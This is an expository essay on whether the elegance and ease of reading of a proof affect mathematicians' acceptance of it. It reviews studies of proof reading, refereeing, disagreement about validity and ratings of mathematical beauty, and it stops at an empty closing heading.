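# How elegance and ease of reading affect whether mathematicians accept a proof

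## What does it take for mathematicians to accept a proof?

A mathematical proof is an argument meant to show that a conclusion must hold, given assumptions that its readers already accept. Mathematicians judge proofs on aesthetic grounds as well as on whether they work. They call them elegant, ugly, slick or clumsy, and many say that beauty in a proof points to truth. These aesthetic judgements may or may not affect whether a reader thinks the argument is correct. Processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in a text, may also sway the reader. Whether either has this effect, and whether it should, depends a good deal on how mathematicians decide whether to accept a proof in their everyday work.

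A proof is valid if every step follows, so that the argument establishes its conclusion. A reader accepts a proof when she treats it as correct and is ready to rely on its theorem. Readers sometimes accept invalid proofs, a famous example being Alfred Kempe's 1879 argument that four colours are enough for any map. A valid proof can also remain unaccepted while its readers struggle to follow it.

### Informal and formal proofs

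In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos compare the reasons a student might give for believing that the sum of two odd numbers is even. She might point out that the textbook states it. She might try some cases (3 + 5 = 8, 7 + 7 = 14, 13 + 3 = 16) and find no exception. Or she might argue that when an odd number of objects is arranged in pairs, one is left over. The same happens with a second odd number of objects, and the two leftovers can be paired with each other, so the total is even. Only this last argument is a proof. It covers all odd numbers, including those nobody has tried.

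It is an informal proof, which means that its author wrote it for human readers and left out steps they can supply, such as the explanation of why moving objects around doesn't change how many there are. A formal proof is written in a computer language, and every step applies a stated rule of logic. A formal proof of the same theorem would start by defining a number as odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and even if it equals 2k. Its author would then write the two odd numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, add them, and rearrange the sum into 2(a + b + 1), citing at each line the law of arithmetic that justifies the step. The last line would state that the sum is even because it equals 2k with k = a + b + 1. A program called a proof assistant can check such a proof mechanically.

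Published proofs are almost always informal. Greiffenhagen (2023) explains in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* that authors leave out routine steps on purpose, because a text with every step in it would be too long for anyone to take in. Phrases such as "it is easy to see that" mark these omissions, though what counts as routine varies with the reader. The philosopher Don Fallis argues that neither the author nor any reader has ever filled some of the gaps in published proofs, a point that Weber and colleagues take up. So a person who checks an informal proof has to supply the missing steps or decide that she can do without them, not just confirm that each line obeys a rule.

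### How mathematicians read published proofs

Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine tenured mathematicians at one large research university in the northeastern United States about how they read their colleagues' published proofs. They added eight interviews from an earlier study by Weber, in which participants judged whether a set of arguments was correct and described how they did so. From these 17 interviews they built a model with three strategies: relying on other mathematicians who have already read the proof, reading line by line, and reading in modules, which means breaking the proof into sections and asking whether the methods in them could work.

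The mathematicians were quite open about relying on others. Six of the nine said they sometimes read a proof to find out whether it is correct, but two said they don't do this for published work. "If it's in a journal, I assume it is," one of them remarked. Another mathematician said she could not use a result whose proof she had not followed, no matter who vouched for it. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) call reliance on the literature a form of knowledge by testimony, and ask how mathematics can keep its reputation for special certainty if some of its proofs rest on testimony.

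Line-by-line reading treats a proof as a chain of inferences. Weber and Mejia-Ramos suggest that the reader gives each inference a rough probability, mostly without noticing, and that her confidence in the whole proof is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. A reader who is 99 per cent sure of each of 100 steps, with independent doubts about each, should be only about 37 per cent sure that all of them are right. It therefore makes sense to work on the least certain steps. Mathematicians often check these steps with informal arguments or examples rather than deduction. In Weber's earlier study, the eight participants were unsure of a claim at 77 points. They built a proper sub-proof in 15 cases, sketched an informal argument in 33, and tried examples in 19, usually a handful and sometimes only one. All nine of the later interviewees said that examples raise their confidence in a proof.

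Modular reading might explain why most published theorems seem to be true even if many papers contain flaws. An editor of *Mathematical Reviews* said, half in jest, that half of all printed mathematics papers do, and the remark is often repeated. Readers who attend to the plan of a proof can be right about the theorem while missing slips in the detail. One interviewee admitted that even as a referee he does not go through every step. He looks for the big idea and, if it makes sense, expects the rest to work. Weber and Mejia-Ramos offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and the figure of one half is an anecdote, so neither deserves much weight.

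Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014) then tested the findings in a survey of 118 mathematicians at top departments in the United States, published under the same main title, *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*. Most respondents read published proofs for insight rather than to check them. The review by Weber and colleagues reports that 72 per cent agreed it is "not uncommon" for them to believe a proof is correct because a journal published it, while 12 per cent disagreed. It also reports that 67 per cent said the quality of the journal raises their confidence, and 83 per cent said something similar about an author they trust. The majorities are large, but "not uncommon" is a mild phrase that might mean once a week or a few times in a career, and the answers are self-reported. Dreher and Heinze (2018) caution that the earlier studies of how mathematicians accept proofs were mostly exploratory,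 with fairly small samples.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested whether an author's name affects how persuasive mathematicians find an argument. They asked 190 mathematicians to rate an argument from 0 to 100. Half were told that it came from a textbook by J. E. Littlewood, a celebrated analyst, and they rated it more than 17 points higher than the others did. But the argument was not a deductive proof, and the effect vanished when the experimenters used real proofs, possibly because those proofs were simple. The mathematicians also rated only how persuasive the argument was, not whether it was correct.

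All of this evidence except the experiment depends on what people say about their reading, and eye-tracking gives some reason to treat such reports with care. Weber proposed from his interviews that mathematicians first skim a proof for its structure and then read it closely. Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged purported proofs, and found no sign of an initial skim. Weber and Mejia-Ramos reanalysed the data and came to the opposite conclusion. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* that the reanalysis relied on an invalid assumption. The recordings also showed the mathematicians going back to look for what a step rested on. Their eyes moved back and forth between parts of the text significantly more than the students' did, particularly where the proof left the reason for a deduction unstated, as one of the researchers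 describes in an Oxford University Press blog post (2016).

### What referees do

Before a journal publishes a paper, it asks a referee, usually another specialist in the field, to read it. This is the only routine occasion on which someone is asked to judge whether a proof is correct. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people, 87 of them editors of mathematics journals and the rest employees of publishers, and collected 100 technical referee reports. Most journals ask for only one report on correctness because checking a proof is so much work. Interviewees put the average at eight to ten hours per paper, though one said 50 hours was not unusual and another had spent about six weeks working on nothing but one paper.

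Most referees spend those hours selectively, looking first for the main structure of the argument and then for the place where the difficulty has to be. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper on a well-known question at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". Referees read suspicious parts closely and plausible parts lightly or not at all. Their suspicion comes partly from the mathematics, such as a conclusion too strong for the methods behind it, and partly from the prose. If the writing suddenly becomes careless or the level of detail changes, a referee may want to check every word from then on. The way a proof reads therefore affects which parts referees check closely, and a mistake in a smooth, plausible passage is the least likely to get a second look.

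Referees seldom find an error that destroys a result. Much more often they report that they cannot follow a step, sometimes without knowing whether the fault is in the proof or in themselves. Authors can usually supply the missing detail. Andrew Wiles answered many emailed questions from Nick Katz, a referee of his proof of Fermat's last theorem, until one exposed a fundamental flaw that Katz had missed when he attended Wiles's lectures on the material. Wiles later repaired it with Richard Taylor. Occasionally the author believes that the argument is a proof, the referee remains unconvinced, and neither can settle the matter. One editor could not find a referee for a paper and learned at a party that this was because specialists doubted the result but had not found a mistake.

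An author's reputation also matters. Referees commonly know who wrote the paper, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that they read established authors less strictly, but only in areas where those authors have a record, and that they give more scrutiny to newcomers and people known for sloppy papers. Among 54 experienced referees whom Mejia-Ramos and Weber surveyed, 39 per cent agreed that it is not uncommon for them to be very confident in a manuscript's proof because they trust its author, and 41 per cent disagreed. In the same survey, 43 per cent agreed that when a statement in a proof is not immediately clear to them, they may check one or more well-chosen cases, assume that the statement is correct and read on.

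Peer review "adds a bit of certainty", as one editor put it, but editors do not claim that it certifies a proof, and the author remains responsible for errors. Serious mistakes tend to be found later, when someone, often the author, tries to use the result, so mistakes in a paper that nobody uses can remain indefinitely. Greiffenhagen's interviews lean towards higher-ranking journals, and several editors thought refereeing was much less thorough at lower-ranking ones, so this account probably makes refereeing look more rigorous than it is overall.

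### Experts can disagree about validity

*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) tested whether mathematicians agree about a short proof when they read it carefully. The experimenters gave 109 research-active mathematicians an argument from undergraduate calculus that purported to prove that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) + c. They told participants that an author had submitted it to the *Mathematical Gazette*, an expository journal, and asked whether it was valid.

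The argument swaps the order of taking a limit and integrating. An argument of this type can start by treating 1/x as the limit of xᵏ as k approaches −1. By the standard rule for powers, the integral of xᵏ from 1 to x is (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1), which approaches ln(x) as k approaches −1. This gives the limit of the integrals, but the theorem is about the integral of the limit, and the two can differ. For example, a function that equals n between 0 and 1/n and zero everywhere else has an integral of 1 however large n becomes. At any fixed point, though, the function eventually drops to zero and stays there as n grows, so the integral of the limit is 0. The swap is valid for 1/x, but the argument in the study did not say why.

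Of the 109 mathematicians, 29 (27 per cent) judged the argument valid and 80 (73 per cent) judged it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17 per cent of the pure mathematicians. To check whether carelessness explained the split, the experimenters then told everyone that a mathematician had objected to the unexplained exchange. More than 80 per cent in both groups found the objection reasonable. Yet 24 of the 29 who had called the argument valid said the objection was not enough to make it invalid, as did 24 per cent of those who had called it invalid. So most of the disagreement was about how much an author may leave out. Those who judged the argument invalid were more confident in their verdict.

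Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity, but this may not apply widely, since they used only one argument with one conspicuous gap. Two smaller studies offer some support. In these, a total of 20 mathematicians judged two short arguments in elementary number theory, one of which two former research mathematicians had picked as plainly valid and the other as invalid. Only 14 of the 20 agreed about the valid argument and 12 about the invalid one. By contrast, Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong consensus on typical proofs with standard methods. Their participants divided over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and knew that colleagues might see these differently. Together, the studies suggest that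 mathematicians usually agree about validity, but agree less when a proof takes an unusual form or leaves out an important step.

### Accepting, understanding, liking and valuing

Besides judging whether a proof is valid, a reader may understand it, like it or value it. She can do most of these without the others.

Mathematicians commonly accept proofs without understanding them, and large parts of mathematics depend on this. By one estimate, a complete proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a major branch of algebra, would run to over 10,000 pages. Most mathematicians accept the result, though few have read the whole proof. Michael Aschbacher, who has written about the proof, thinks it certainly contains undiscovered errors but still considers the theorem proven. An interviewee of Weber and Mejia-Ramos distinguished two kinds of understanding,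 knowing why each step holds and seeing the big idea. A reader who sees the big idea may still withhold acceptance because of a gap. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians to compare proofs of the same proposition by how well they explain it, and found extremely high agreement. But mathematicians could agree completely about which proof gives more insight without settling whether any of the proofs is valid.

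Aesthetic words express liking, although Inglis and Aberdein note in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?* that some philosophers suspect "beautiful" is a way of saying that a proof enlightens. A mathematician can find a proof beautiful without having checked it. Valuing a proof means judging it worth having. One journal editor among the 2011 interviewees was reluctant, for reasons unrelated to correctness, to publish papers that apply the idea of a recent proof in a straightforward way to get a new theorem. The most prestigious journals often collect quick opinions on a paper's importance first, and have the proofs checked only if those opinions are favourable. A paper can also keep some value when its proof fails, as editors said of work by authors with a record of interesting papers.

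If people in a reading experiment call a tidier version of a proof more pleasing, clearer or more persuasive, that alone doesn't show whether they would accept it as correct.

### Sensitivity and response bias

If an experiment finds that people accept polished proofs more often than rough ones, the polish may have helped them recognize valid proofs, or it may have made them more willing to accept any proof. Psychologists separate these effects by measuring sensitivity, which is how well a checker tells valid proofs from invalid ones, and response bias, which is the checker's tendency to answer "valid" whether or not the proof is valid.

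An invented example shows the difference. A checker reads 100 valid and 100 invalid proofs and accepts 90 of the valid ones and 30 of the invalid ones. An editor then polishes the prose of all 200 without touching the mathematics, and a comparable checker accepts 95 and 45. Write H for the share of valid proofs that the checker accepts and F for the share of invalid ones. The usual measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

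c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.3) is about −0.52.

The formulas are based on a model in which each proof gives the checker a stronger or weaker impression of soundness. The impressions from invalid proofs follow a bell curve, and those from valid proofs follow another of the same width, further to the right. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. If it is zero, the checker is guessing. The checker accepts any proof that gives an impression above some cut-off, and the criterion, c, is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A criterion of zero favours neither acceptance nor rejection, a positive one is strict, and a negative one is lenient.

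| Case | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before polishing | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| After polishing | 95 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 1.77 | −0.76 |
| For contrast, a rewrite that improves checking | 95 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 2.49 | −0.40 |

After polishing, sensitivity barely changes and the criterion falls from −0.38 to −0.76, so the checker is more lenient but no better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. Correct verdicts fall from 160 out of 200 to 150, and the share of accepted proofs that are invalid rises from a quarter to nearly a third. An experimenter who had used only valid proofs would have seen acceptances rise from 90 to 95 and might have reported that polish helps people recognise a good proof. In the third row, polish does help, since d′ rises while the criterion stays about the same.

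These numbers can't be estimated from the calculus study, because all 109 mathematicians judged a single argument. The applied mathematicians accepted it far more often, but they may be more lenient about proofs in general, or only about this type of gap. To estimate d′, an experimenter needs many valid and invalid proofs and must know beforehand which are which. A panel of experts could not have determined whether an argument like the one about 1/x is valid.

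## What do mathematicians mean by a beautiful proof, and do they agree?

Many mathematicians and philosophers have thought that a beautiful proof is largely a simple one. Inglis and Aberdein (*Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, 2014) call this the classical view and find versions of it in Gauss, Poincaré and the geometer Michael Atiyah, who said that elegance is "more or less synonymous with simplicity". For the philosopher James McAllister, a proof's beauty depends mainly on how far a reader can grasp it "in a single act of mental apprehension". If he is right, calling a proof beautiful is close to saying that it was easy to take in, an ease that psychologists call processing fluency.

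In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy looked for six qualities in a beautiful proof: seriousness, generality, depth, unexpectedness, inevitability and economy. Only economy has much to do with simplicity. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes has several of these qualities. If you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add 1, the resulting number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. It must therefore have a prime factor that is missing from the list. The argument is short, and adding 1 is unexpected, but the conclusion then seems unavoidable. Correctness isn't on Hardy's list, presumably because he took it for granted. Inevitability comes closest, since a reader who feels that a conclusion had to follow is not far from judging that it does.

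### Rating proofs on eighty adjectives

To test the classical view, Inglis and Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to each think of a proof they had recently read or refereed. Participants did not have to identify the proof. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it, including "beautiful", "simple", "ugly", "rigorous", "careless" and "useful".

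The researchers analysed the ratings with factor analysis, a method for finding groups of measurements that rise and fall together. For example, if we measure the height, arm length, leg length and shoulder width of many men, those who are large on one measure tend to be large on the others, so a single number, which we might call body size, sums up much of the data. The analyst infers this number from the correlations instead of measuring it directly. Psychologists have repeatedly found five broad dimensions of personality by applying the same method to adjectives that describe people.

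For proofs, the model treats each rating as a weighted sum:

rating on adjective j = λⱼ₁F₁ + λⱼ₂F₂ + … + λⱼ₅F₅ + remainder

The F's are the proof's positions on five underlying factors. The weights λ, called loadings, measure how strongly an adjective is linked to a factor and usually lie between −1 and 1. The analyst chooses the loadings that best reproduce the correlations among all 80 adjectives.

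The five factors accounted for 44.7 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Inglis and Aberdein set aside one factor, which grouped words such as "crude", "careless" and "flimsy", because it seemed to reflect only how rarely participants thought a word fitted their proof. They named the other four themselves.

| Dimension | Adjectives with strong loadings | Loading of "beautiful" |
|---|---|---|
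| Aesthetics | striking, ingenious, inspired, profound | 0.69 |
| Intricacy | dense, difficult, intricate; "simple" at the opposite end | −0.24 |
| Utility | practical, informative, efficient, applicable | 0.15 |
| Precision | precise, careful, meticulous, rigorous | 0.15 |

The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was 0.078, not significantly different from zero. With 255 raters, the margin of error is about 0.12 either way, so there may be a weak correlation, but a strong one is unlikely. "Elegant" and "simple" correlated at only 0.15, despite Atiyah's remark. The words that correlated most strongly with "beautiful" were "elegant" (0.75), "pleasing" (0.68), "appealing" (0.62) and "ingenious" (0.60).

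The loadings help to explain the near-zero figure. If the factors are uncorrelated, the model predicts the correlation between two adjectives by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding up the products. For "beautiful" and "simple", taking the four dimensions in the order of the table and then the discarded factor, this gives

(0.688 × −0.119) + (−0.243 × −0.581) + (0.148 × 0.217) + (0.147 × −0.034) + (−0.275 × 0.057) ≈ 0.07

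The second product, about 0.14, weakly supports the classical view, because the proofs that people called beautiful tended to be a little less intricate. But the first product is about −0.08, because simple proofs were slightly less likely to seem striking or ingenious.

Inglis and Aberdein suggest that memory might explain why so many mathematicians believe beautiful proofs are simple. People remember simple sentences better than complicated ones, and the same may be true of proofs. A mathematician asked to think of a beautiful proof would then tend to recall a simple one. This explanation is plausible, but Inglis and Aberdein didn't test it.

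"Simple" is also ambiguous, since it might mean short, elementary, easy to follow or free of heavy machinery. Mathematicians use the word often. *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) reports 223 uses of "simple proof" on MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians ask and answer questions, compared with 36 of "elegant proof" and 23 of "beautiful proof". Words that describe ease of reading more directly had a somewhat stronger link to beauty. In the adjective ratings, "beautiful" correlated with "lucid" at 0.36, "clear" at 0.27, "confusing" at −0.27 and "awkward" at −0.39. So there is a modest connection between finding a proof beautiful and finding it easy to read.

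### Beauty and precision

Precision, the dimension closest to correctness, was separate from aesthetics. "Beautiful" correlated at 0.28 with "precise", 0.25 with "careful", 0.22 with "rigorous" and only 0.06 with "meticulous". A mathematician who called a proof beautiful was therefore just slightly more likely to call it rigorous. If readers had based every adjective on a single overall impression of the proof, these correlations should have been much higher.

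The researchers first tried a version of factor analysis that lets factors correlate, and found that no two shared as much as a tenth of their variance. They then used a version that forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so the choice of method doesn't by itself explain the result.

These results don't show whether beauty affects acceptance. Nobody asked the participants whether the proofs they described were valid, and ratings of precision can't settle that, since a sketchy proof can be valid and a meticulously written one can contain a false step. A bigger problem is that participants described proofs they had recently read or refereed, and few called them careless, flimsy or incomplete. If they accepted nearly all of these proofs, acceptance varied too little to reveal any relationship with beauty. Inglis and Aberdein remark that mathematicians have to think an argument valid before they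 count it as a proof at all, so in their view an invalid argument can't be a beautiful proof. A study of beauty's influence on acceptance would need readers who don't yet know whether the arguments they are given are valid, and some of those arguments would have to be invalid.

### Do mathematicians agree about beauty?

The physicist Paul Dirac claimed that mathematical beauty "is the same in all countries and at all periods of time". The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota thought a theorem's beauty was as objective as its truth. Their claim matters here because a proof's validity is the same for every reader. If half its readers find it beautiful and half find it ugly, their impressions can't all reflect whether it is valid. Each reader's impression could still influence whether she accepts the proof.

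David Wells made an early attempt in 1990 to test whether mathematicians agree about beauty. He asked readers of the *Mathematical Intelligencer* to score the beauty of 24 theorems from 0 to 10, and 68 replied. The favourites were Euler's equation e^(iπ) = −1, his formula V + F = E + 2 for the corners, faces and edges of a polyhedron, and the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The lowest score went to an elaborate identity about the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum.

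Some readers who replied marked down the theorem that every prime of the form 4n + 1 is a sum of two squares in exactly one way (13 = 4 + 9, for example) because it lacks a simple proof. Other theorems lost marks because their proofs were too easy. Wells concluded that the idea of broad agreement is "at best grossly oversimplified", though he called his own survey small and crude. Inglis and Aberdein cite the survey as evidence of disagreement, whereas Johnson and Steinerberger (2019), in *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, take it to show a reasonable level of agreement. Both readings are plausible, since a few famous theorems can have the highest average scores even when individual scores vary widely. Wells also printed the theorems without proofs, so his survey provides little direct evidence about proofs.

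Inglis and Aberdein chose a proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem for a single-proof test. The theorem states that if finitely many points in the plane do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. It can fail for infinitely many points. For example, in an infinite square grid, every line through two points passes through infinitely many more.

L. M. Kelly's proof starts by pairing each line that passes through at least two of the points with each of the points not on it. There are finitely many such pairs, so one of them, a point P₀ and a line ℓ₀, has the smallest distance between point and line. Kelly claims that ℓ₀ contains exactly two of the points.

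Suppose ℓ₀ contains three or more of the points. Let Q be the spot on ℓ₀ closest to P₀. At least two of the points on ℓ₀ must lie on the same side of Q, if a point at Q counts as on either side. Call the nearer one P₁ and the farther one P₂, and draw the line ℓ₁ through P₀ and P₂. Then P₁ is closer to ℓ₁ than P₀ is to ℓ₀, which contradicts the choice of the smallest distance.

The printed proof gives no argument for this last comparison, so the reader has to confirm it from a figure. The missing step uses the triangle P₀QP₂, which has a right angle at Q and its longest side along ℓ₁. Q is closer to ℓ₁ than to P₀. Since P₁ is either at Q or between Q and P₂, it is no farther from ℓ₁ than Q is.

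This proof appears in *Proofs from THE BOOK*, an anthology by Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler. The title refers to the mathematician Paul Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of the perfect proofs. Aigner and Ziegler describe Kelly's proof as "simply the best", so Inglis and Aberdein expected most mathematicians to rate it highly.

The 112 mathematicians who were shown the proof, 83 per cent of them in pure mathematics, disagreed about its qualities. The researchers didn't tell them where it came from. Participants rated it using four adjectives for each dimension, giving each dimension a score from 4 to 20. On aesthetics, 60.4 per cent scored it below the midpoint of 12 and 31.5 per cent above. Ratings of intricacy, utility and precision were also widely spread, so participants disagreed about how careful and rigorous the proof was as well as about its appeal. This fits with the disagreement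 about validity described earlier. When the researchers grouped similar responses, 51 participants had rated the proof high on everything except intricacy, 25 had found it useful but neither attractive nor precise, and 36 had rated it low on every dimension. Neither field nor career stage predicted who would like it.

This result comes from one proof and one measure of aesthetics, based on the four adjectives "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking". The measure didn't include "beautiful", which correlated with "profound" at only 0.46 in the earlier study. Some readers may have thought Kelly's half-page argument beautiful but not profound, and their ratings would have been low on this scale.

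### Agreement between groups and between individuals

Johnson and Steinerberger asked whether people without advanced training share any sense of mathematical beauty. They recruited 300 Americans online to read four short arguments and rate how similar each was to four landscape paintings. One argument was Gauss's trick for adding the numbers from 1 to 100, which pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on. Participants agreed slightly more than chance would predict. The highest agreement was 37 per cent, against 25 per cent by chance, for two pairings, one of which matched a geometric series with a view of Yosemite by Albert Bierstadt. The typical participant's ratings correlated at 0.22 with the average of everyone else's. The task measured how people matched arguments to paintings, which they might have done for reasons unrelated to beauty.

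In a later study, Johnson and Steinerberger asked another group to rate the beauty of the same arguments directly. A geometric proof of a summation formula averaged highest, at 4.27, and an argument from the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two) averaged lowest, at 2.56. The paintings averaged between 7.25 and 8.49. For the arguments, they report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97. Alpha measures the reliability of the group's average and rises with the number of raters, so a high value doesn't show that individuals nearly all agree. With the 206 people left after exclusions, this value corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.14 between two typical individuals.

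Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023), in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, found much more agreement among mathematicians. They used comparative judgement, in which participants see two items and choose the more beautiful one. In their first study, 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates each made 20 choices from a set of 20 equations. The researchers used each group's choices to score the equations. The British mathematicians' scores correlated at 0.846 with the Chinese mathematicians' and at 0.781 with the undergraduates'. All three groups ranked Euler's equation first.

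The second study used proofs, but on a smaller scale. Thirty-one mathematicians from one British department each made eight choices from a set of eight proofs, five of which came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Euclid's proof about primes ranked highest, and an algebraic proof of an inequality about polynomials ranked lowest. To check reliability, the researchers repeatedly split the judges into two random groups and found an average correlation of 0.643 between the groups' scores, a little lower than for the equations. No Chinese mathematicians took part, so the finding of agreement across cultures applies only to equations.

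These correlations also describe groups. The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j depends on the difference between their scores, βᵢ and βⱼ:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Euclid's proof scored 1.132 and the algebraic proof −0.830, so the model predicts that about 88 per cent of judges would prefer Euclid's. Averaged over all 28 possible pairs, however, it predicts that only about 68 per cent would agree with the ranking. So two groups of mathematicians can produce similar rankings even though many people in each group would dispute them.

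### Why the studies conflict

Sa and colleagues think the conflict is mainly due to the method. Suppose one mathematician would score three proofs 16, 13 and 10 for beauty, and another would score them 10, 7 and 4. They rank the proofs in the same order, but the second marks more harshly. A study that showed them only the middle proof would record a disagreement, with one score above the midpoint and one below. Comparative judgement removes this problem because nobody has to decide how beautiful a proof must be to deserve a particular score. Another study that used relative judgements had students sort 64 equations into nine piles. It also found agreement, and mathematics students agreed more than other students did.

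But comparisons hide disagreement about whether a proof is beautiful at all. A judge has to choose even if she finds neither proof beautiful, so two mathematicians could rank a set of proofs the same way even if one admires most of them and the other admires none. That difference could matter for acceptance, since people usually read proofs one at a time.

People will also agree more easily about a set that ranges from Euler's equation to a technical identity in geometry than about proofs of similar quality. Sa and colleagues showed that agreement does not depend on using equations instead of proofs, but their eight proofs included one of the most famous in mathematics. They did not measure participants' familiarity with the items, and they acknowledge that repeated exposure might explain some of the agreement.

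Even one person's taste varies somewhat over time. In a brain-imaging study that Sa and colleagues discuss, 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations twice, two or three weeks apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.612. Some of the difference may be due to the second scale, which offered only "ugly", "neutral" and "beautiful". Still, agreement between different mathematicians is unlikely to be much higher than this.

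Differences in method probably also explain the conflicting results about simplicity. Sa and colleagues found that British mathematicians preferred shorter equations, with ten extra characters lowering an equation's score by about 0.89, nearly a quarter of the range. The undergraduates showed the same preference, and the Chinese mathematicians showed a weaker one that was not statistically significant. Some of the shortest equations, such as Euler's and Pythagoras's, are also among the best known. These results give the classical view only limited support, because an equation's length is very different from a proof's simplicity, and the researchers did not test whether simplicity predicted preferences among the proofs.

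A direct test would have the same mathematicians both rate and compare the same set of proofs, ideally unfamiliar ones. Until someone runs this test, it seems most reasonable to think that mathematicians roughly agree on how proofs rank, especially the most and least beautiful ones, but differ a good deal about any particular proof.

### The effect of a famous source

It is odd that Dirac, Rota and others were so sure mathematicians agree about beauty if individuals differ so much. Inglis and Aberdein thought the explanation might be social. Outside experiments, mathematicians usually know what their colleagues admire, and may adjust their own opinions to match. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people can misjudge even the length of a line after hearing others give the wrong answer.

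*Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?* analysed responses to Kelly's proof from a new group of 194 mathematicians at British and American universities. Half saw a brief note that the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, and the others saw the same text without the note. Everyone used the 20-adjective scale from the earlier study.

Pure mathematicians who saw the note rated the proof's aesthetics 12.69 on average, barely above the scale's midpoint, compared with 10.55 for those who did not see it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 0.71 to 3.58 points, on a scale with a range of 16. Applied mathematicians and statisticians showed no effect, averaging 10.43 with the note and 10.81 without it. The researchers think the title meant little to them because fewer of them know Erdős's joke. This explanation is sensible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the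 results and had not asked participants whether they knew the book.

A reader who learns that two experienced editors picked out a proof as exceptional may look at it again, notice an idea she had missed, and rate the proof higher on her own judgment. The experiment can't distinguish this from conformity. As Inglis and Aberdein point out, it also doesn't show that mathematical beauty is unreal, because Asch's lines had definite lengths whatever people said about them. But it does weaken the argument that beauty is objective because mathematicians agree about it, since some of that agreement may come from reputation.

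The note had no detectable effect on ratings of precision, intricacy or utility. Inglis and Aberdein therefore argue that it did not simply improve participants' general opinion of the proof, in the way that a famous author's name seems to make some arguments more persuasive. So a cue can make pure mathematicians find a proof more ingenious or striking without making them find it noticeably more rigorous. This is indirect evidence that beauty does not strongly influence acceptance, but the researchers designed the experiment to detect a change in aesthetic ratings, and it could have missed a small change in precision ratings. They also never asked whether the proof was valid. If they had, the note could have changed few answers, because the proof was short and correct and the theorem was well known.

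## Is beauty in a proof a sign that the reader has understood it?

The adjective ratings show which words mathematicians use together, but not what they mean by "beautiful". A mathematician who calls a proof beautiful might mean that it gives her aesthetic pleasure, as a piece of music does, or only that it helped her understand the theorem. The difference matters for acceptance, because a reader who understands a proof is more likely to notice a false step than one who simply enjoys it.

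### "Beautiful" as a word for understanding

The philosopher Rom Harré argued in *Quasi-Aesthetic Appraisals* (1958) that people who use aesthetic words about a proof are not really appraising it aesthetically. In his view, calling a proof "elegant" doesn't praise its looks, just as calling it "good" doesn't praise its morals. He also noticed that mathematicians use few aesthetic words, saying "beautiful" and "elegant" but not "charming" or "handsome". Rieger replies in *The Beautiful Art of Mathematics* (2018) that mathematics may offer a narrower range of experiences than painting or music, but that those experiences can still be aesthetic.

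In *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Beauty* (1997), the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota argued that mathematicians who talk about beauty are really talking about enlightenment. A proof enlightens a reader when she sees how the theorem relates to other results and why it matters, which she can fail to see even after verifying every step. Rota called talk of beauty a "copout" that lets mathematicians avoid the concept of enlightenment. He claimed that they dislike any concept that comes in degrees, as enlightenment does. This is a strange explanation, since beauty comes in degrees too.

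The philosopher Cain Todd made a more systematic case in 2008, which *Fitting Feelings and Elegant Proofs* (Todd, 2018) restates before defending a different view. When mathematicians explain why a proof is elegant, they mention its simplicity, economy, depth or rigour, which are also reasons to think it does its job well. Art critics can hold symmetry or simplicity against a painting, but nobody seems to call a proof clumsy because it is simple. Mathematicians also seem to disagree less about elegance than critics do about art, although this last point looks doubtful given the wide spread of ratings for Kelly's proof.

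The adjective study provides some evidence for Rota's view. Blåsjö (2018), in *Mathematicians Versus Philosophers in Recent Work on Mathematical Beauty*, lists the adjectives that correlated most strongly with "beautiful". "Enlightening" ranked seventh and "simple" 53rd. But people who like a proof may apply many favourable words to it. "Ingenious" and "striking" also ranked higher than "enlightening", though they have less to do with understanding.

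### The case for taking mathematicians at their word

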